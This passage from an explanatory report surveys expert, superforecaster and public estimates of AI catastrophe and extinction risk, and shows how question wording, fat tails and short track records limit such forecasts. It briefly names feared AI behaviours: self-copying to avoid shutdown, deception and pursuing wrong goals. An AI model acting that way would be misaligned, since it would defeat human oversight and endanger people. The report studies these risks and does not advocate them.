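| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
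|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order of these five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The probabilities are further apart but also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for competition runs from 12% to about 22% and overlaps the intervals for the two highest probabilities.

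Experts expected measures against AI risks to make all 24 risks less severe, some more than others. With these measures, the chance they gave to a catastrophe from competition fell by about ten percentage points, to below the chances for environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and AIs that pursue the wrong goals (9%). Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks without new measures, but with them it tied with dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts who commented on environmental harm expected data centres to keep using a lot of energy whatever happens. However, only 34 experts claimed expertise in this risk, the fewest for any of the 24.

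Measures seem to help most with competition, but that doesn't necessarily mean governments should start there. The research team warns that the risks with the highest chance of catastrophe also had the most room to fall. The description of the measures was also deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another an international treaty.

The order was different when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24% and large-scale disinformation with 22%. Overreliance on AI came 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The orders may differ partly because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

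The probabilities of catastrophe are very high for a five-year period. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, reports that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If those risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The team warns against concluding that a catastrophe is probable, because the risks are likely to be correlated. The risks also overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

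The broad definition of a catastrophe explains some of the rest. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a global collapse of democracy, the loss of privacy worldwide, or $100 billion in financial losses, which is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, which they may have chosen because those risks worried them.

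### How likely is a global catastrophe?

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, used a much stricter definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is now over 800 million people. The experts answered for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and for one in which it is rapid. Their median answers were:

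| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by the later dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act before so many people died.

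The table has no row for moderate progress, the scenario that LEAP's panel thinks most likely. Earlier in 2026, LEAP's AI experts gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of about 20%, 55% and 25%. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the risks under the other two, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8% with those weights. This range combines medians from different questions, so it only approximates the risk that the panel sees.

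The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, their median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share thought it would contribute to almost any future disaster, including wars and pandemics. Others thought that the older dangers would remain serious even without AI.

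People think smaller disasters are far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by events involving military systems. Both expert groups put the chance of such an event by 2031 at no more than 25%.

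LEAP's forecast is hard to reconcile with the Delphi results. LEAP's panel was asked about any AI disaster that kills 50 people, yet it gives this about the same chance by 2031 as the Delphi experts give to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi study includes harms that LEAP's question leaves out, such as the loss of democracy, and it counts damage that builds up over five years as well as single events. Even so, the comparison suggests that specialists who judge one risk at a time give higher figures than a panel that considers AI disasters as a whole.

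LEAP's experts also forecast some features of AI-Dystopia. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040, but sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian too if AI progress is rapid. Experts also expect Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, up from about $21 billion in 2025.

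### Why sceptics and worried experts stay apart

A median can hide the fact that some people think a catastrophe is nearly inevitable while others think it is barely possible. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were worried about it to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts on AI or its risks. The worried participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, the size of each group doesn't indicate how common its view is.

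Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried expert spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1%, and the worried group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the discussions.

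Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of their disagreement. The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas of thinking, and the median worried expert gave 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they calculated that even a top crux would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

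An invented example shows why one test result can't do much more. A worried expert whose estimate is 20% thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find these abilities, and would move to 24% if it did and 14% if it didn't. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance, and would move to 0.6% if it did and about 0.07% if it didn't. If METR finds the abilities, the sceptic's estimate becomes five times as high, but the gap between the two widens from about 20 points to more than 23. The gap narrows only if METR doesn't find them. Evidence that supports one side can increase the disagreement even when both people respond to it sensibly.

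The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years instead of ending in 2100, and included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the worried experts 40%. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. So a large part of the dispute is about speed. The worried experts put most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

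The rest of the disagreement concerns how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The groups approached these questions with different precedents in mind. The sceptics noted that the world has usually changed gradually. The worried experts pointed out that many of the large mammals on most continents died out when humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

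Three years later, some specialists remain just as worried. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

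## How reliable are probabilities for events without precedent?

People's estimates for very unlikely events can change enormously with how the question is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, for the percentage chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. The institute then showed the same people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They answered again, this time in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

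Extinction had become 750,000 times less likely, though nobody had learned anything new about it.

Both formats can distort the answer. Most percentages people see in daily life are well within the range from 1 to 99. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance has to write 0.0001%, and may well write 1% instead. According to Rethink Priorities (2024), the most common answer in its earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives Lina Khan as another example in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist that she was an optimist about AI, and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

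Odds with examples can lead people to give answers that are too low. When the institute removed the least likely examples in a follow-up survey, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of. Odds are also hard to compare. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance, because 700 is the larger number. It suggests giving the same figure in more than one format.

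Giving people the known probabilities of other events can also help. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, but the lightning figure is much less helpful for estimating the probability of an AI scenario.

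The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show which mattered more. A test with four groups, using percentages and odds, each with and without examples, would separate the two effects. At the time of the interview, nobody had tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters, who should be harder to sway because they have thought about such numbers before. It is unknown how much harder, but even a thousandth of the public's effect would change their estimates by a factor of 750.

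Bouchard cited this result against LEAP, the institute's expert panel. Connacher Murphy replied that it shows a problem with measuring low probabilities, which is different from the general problem of wording. That is a fair defence of the panel's percentages for slow, moderate and rapid progress, which lie in the middle of the range, but it doesn't defend very low figures such as the panel's 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

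Extinction from any cause received a higher probability than extinction caused by AI in both formats. This is only slightly reassuring, because the first risk includes the second and the reverse order would have broken the conjunction rule.

### Dates that move by decades

Wording affects specialists too, even when the event isn't especially unlikely. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 round (2060 and 2164) and more than sixty years in the 2016 round.

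Before giving their forecasts, people who were asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. Only the people who were asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap is also much smaller at the 10% level, which the forecasts reach in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. So the two groups differed more about how long full automation might take if it didn't come soon than about whether it could come soon.

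The other large effect came from the form of the question. The 50% point was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey in the series, reports an effect of this kind in all its prediction questions and in pilot studies. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will, while someone answering for fixed years can give probabilities that never exceed 30%.

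The survey team gives the two forms equal weight, so the average will be right only if their errors happen to cancel.

Changes over time are easier to trust than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The researchers must have changed their minds, or at least the later sample expected faster progress than the earlier one. But the combined date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. A forecast that can move so far in one eventful year was probably poorly supported.

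### Why a good record may not carry over

Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions such as whether a government will fall this year. They can count how often governments in similar trouble have fallen, and they find out within months whether they were right. Forecasters have no earlier cases to count of a civilization building machines more capable than itself, so they use comparisons such as electricity or the arrival of humans on new continents. The choice of comparison largely determines the answer. Someone forecasting the world of 2050 also can't learn from the result before making the next forecast.

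Low probabilities are especially hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each of them 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, because the chance of seeing no disasters is 90% if the second is right and 37% if the first is. To learn as much about forecasters who say 0.01% and 0.001%, we would need a list of 10,000 disasters.

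Karger proposes getting round this by starting with small probabilities that researchers already know, such as the chance of dying from lightning this year, to find out which ways of asking produce the best answers. Researchers would then ask about something less certain, such as the chance of dying from lightning in 50 years' time. This could improve the form of the questions, but at some point researchers would still have to move from events with a known frequency to events without one.

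Some evidence about longer horizons comes from Tetlock and Karvetski (2024), who analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. They deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so the results are a weak basis for confidence in forecasts about AI, which has been changing quickly.

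### How likely, and how bad

An accurate probability can still leave out what a planner most needs to know. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, has made this criticism of forecasting tournaments. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued against single forecasts for *fat-tailed* quantities, such as pandemic deaths, where a few extreme cases can account for most of the total. The published version called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defended superforecasting in *False Dichotomy Alert*, and Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation*.

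Their argument starts from the difference between the chance that losses exceed a threshold K and the losses to expect from such events. If Pₓ is the chance that losses exceed x, then

expected loss from events above K = K × P_K + ∫ Pₓ dx, with the integral running from K upwards

The first term is the probability multiplied by the threshold. The second covers everything beyond the threshold and can be far larger.

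Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 10,000 deaths. In a common model of extreme events, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^−α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. With an α of 3, the expected loss is 15,000 deaths, so the simple multiplication is not far off. With an α of 1.1, it is 110,000. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for wars and pandemics, which makes the expected loss infinite in this model. The death toll can't exceed the world's population, but even with a limit of 8 billion, an α of 0.5 gives an expected loss of about 1.8 million. The probability is 1% in every case, so estimating it well doesn't help a forecaster distinguish between them.

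Small errors in probability can also lead to large errors in the estimated size of an event. Suppose a planner wants to know what death toll has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and relies on a forecaster whose probabilities are all double the correct values. The planner's figure will be 26% too high if α is 3, and four times the correct figure if α is 0.5. Taleb and colleagues also doubt that better probabilities are much use. They ask what a military planner would do differently on hearing that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea was 17% instead of 15%.

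Tetlock and his co-authors answered that the tournaments had a different purpose. American intelligence agencies paid for them to improve analysts' judgment on questions that would soon have an answer, and the organizers chose questions whose outcomes they thought were between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's forecasters had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower (better) than the competition's. Tetlock and his co-authors concede good statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody knows how quickly it would shrink, because this hasn't been tested.

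They also had a good reply to the suggestion that governments should take precautions without trying to estimate probabilities. Taleb's side accepts that some claims of danger are frivolous, but someone has to decide which ones. People have told stories of worldwide disaster about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as well as about pandemics, and dismissing any of these stories means judging it too improbable to act on. Some changes in probability also matter. An American president who heard in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10% would have had reason to prepare.

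The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither claims that forecasting well in the 10–90% range shows that someone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, as they would need to do to judge a low-ranked scenario such as Paperclipalypse. Taleb's point about size also applies to AI scenarios. "A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity" covers everything from 800 million deaths to extinction, so two people who both give it 5% may be imagining very different death tolls.

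### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve judgments on such questions by having people argue about them. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that it had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or other threats. From June to October 2022, participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute paid prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. For questions beyond 2030, it also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say.

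Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| By the end of | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe is defined as in LEAP's question, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000. The groups disagreed much less about the technology than about its consequences. The AI experts gave 2046 as the date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, and the superforecasters gave 2060. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

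The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of discussion. The experts' forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6%, given privately at the start, to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times as high. Karger suspects that news during those months may explain some of the change. Some discussions stalled early, when an expert cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

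Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if people were weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but less so if they were seeking support for what they already believed, with little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

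The reciprocal scores seemed to favour the sceptics, because people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know one another and have discussed forecasting for years. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

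Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between 0.38% and 3%, since both groups may be wrong in the same direction. The selection of participants could have biased either group. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to bother with, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them.

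### What the short-term questions showed

The tournament included questions that would resolve within a few years, so that the institute could later see who had been right. By 2025 it could check 38 of the 172 questions, and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

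| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions are closely related because the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them, so the experts in effect won one large bet rather than four. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the questions are unrelated.

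Both the superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Someone who always expected new technology to arrive quickly would have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate, without special insight into either.

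Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting on their own subjects were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and both groups did far better than the educated public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Neither Futurama nor AI-Dystopia has a current trend to extend, so the trend rule is little help in choosing between them.

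The institute also tested whether people's short-term accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Skill may still matter for long-term questions. Karger and his colleagues found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third made very similar short-term forecasts. If both groups predict much the same for 2024, the events of that year can't show which group is right about 2100. The questions due in 2030 may distinguish them better. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while the experts gave 9%.

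### Newer forecasts against events

More recent forecasts of what AI can do have also tended to be too slow. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of these seven famous mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey had expected AI to need 27 years, rather than three, to have an even chance of being able to solve problems of this kind.

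A single success is weak evidence about whether 60% was the right probability. It favors a forecast of 90% over one of 60% by only 1.5 to 1, and 60% over 30% by 2 to 1. It would be strong evidence against a forecast only if that forecast had been close to zero.

The early date is more informative. Suppose that at the end of 2025 one forecaster gave the event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2040, and another gave it 90%. If both assumed the same chance each year until it happened, the first gave it about 6% a year and the second about 14%. The proof came in the first year, which favours the second forecaster by about 2.4 to 1. This is some reason to think that the experts underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics, but events with a 6% chance do happen, and the experts may not have assumed the same chance each year.

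Checking forecasts early can also mislead, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve before 2040 only if the answer is yes. If 100 such questions each have a true chance of 60%, spread evenly as above, about six will have resolved after a year, all with a yes. A forecaster who said 60% throughout will then seem far too cautious despite being perfectly calibrated.

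Questions about a quantity on a fixed date avoid this trap. In its eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked about METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the record had risen by more than 80% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

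These misses all concern abilities. They are a good reason to doubt late dates for further abilities, but much weaker evidence about whether the results will be good or bad. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. This follow-up question differed slightly from the original because it covered extinction from any cause. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even if rapid progress convinced everyone that AGI was coming, the experts would still think extinction six times as likely as the superforecasters would.

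### Can AI forecast better?

AI systems have become good forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, found that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on Metaculus questions from May to August. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. In September 2026, according to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before.

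This is an impressive record on questions that resolve within months. For such questions, the systems can usually draw on recent news, past frequencies or market prices, and developers can use the results to improve them several times a year. A forecast of the world in 2050 can't be checked against the outcome until then. Even if a system matches the professionals, nobody has established how well they forecast that far ahead.

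*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes strong interest in using language models in place of human experts. Few people know both AI development and a field such as biological weapons, and consulting them is expensive. But participants worried that the method is new and lacks evidence. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people and AI systems, has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

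An AI system would help an organizer find weaknesses in a questionnaire. The organizer could ask it for probabilities of the same scenarios in percentages and in odds, in dozens of orders and with different examples, starting a new session each time so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. If its probability of extinction varied a thousandfold, the organizer would have good reason to test the different versions on people before trusting any one of them. Stable answers would be less informative, because a system can make the same mistake in every format.

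Developers could also test long forecasts without waiting, by training a system only on text written before 1990 and asking it about 2015. They would have to keep later knowledge out of both the training text and the choice of questions, which is difficult. Good results would be the best evidence yet that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but they would come from a period in which nothing like Singularia or Paperclipalypse happened.
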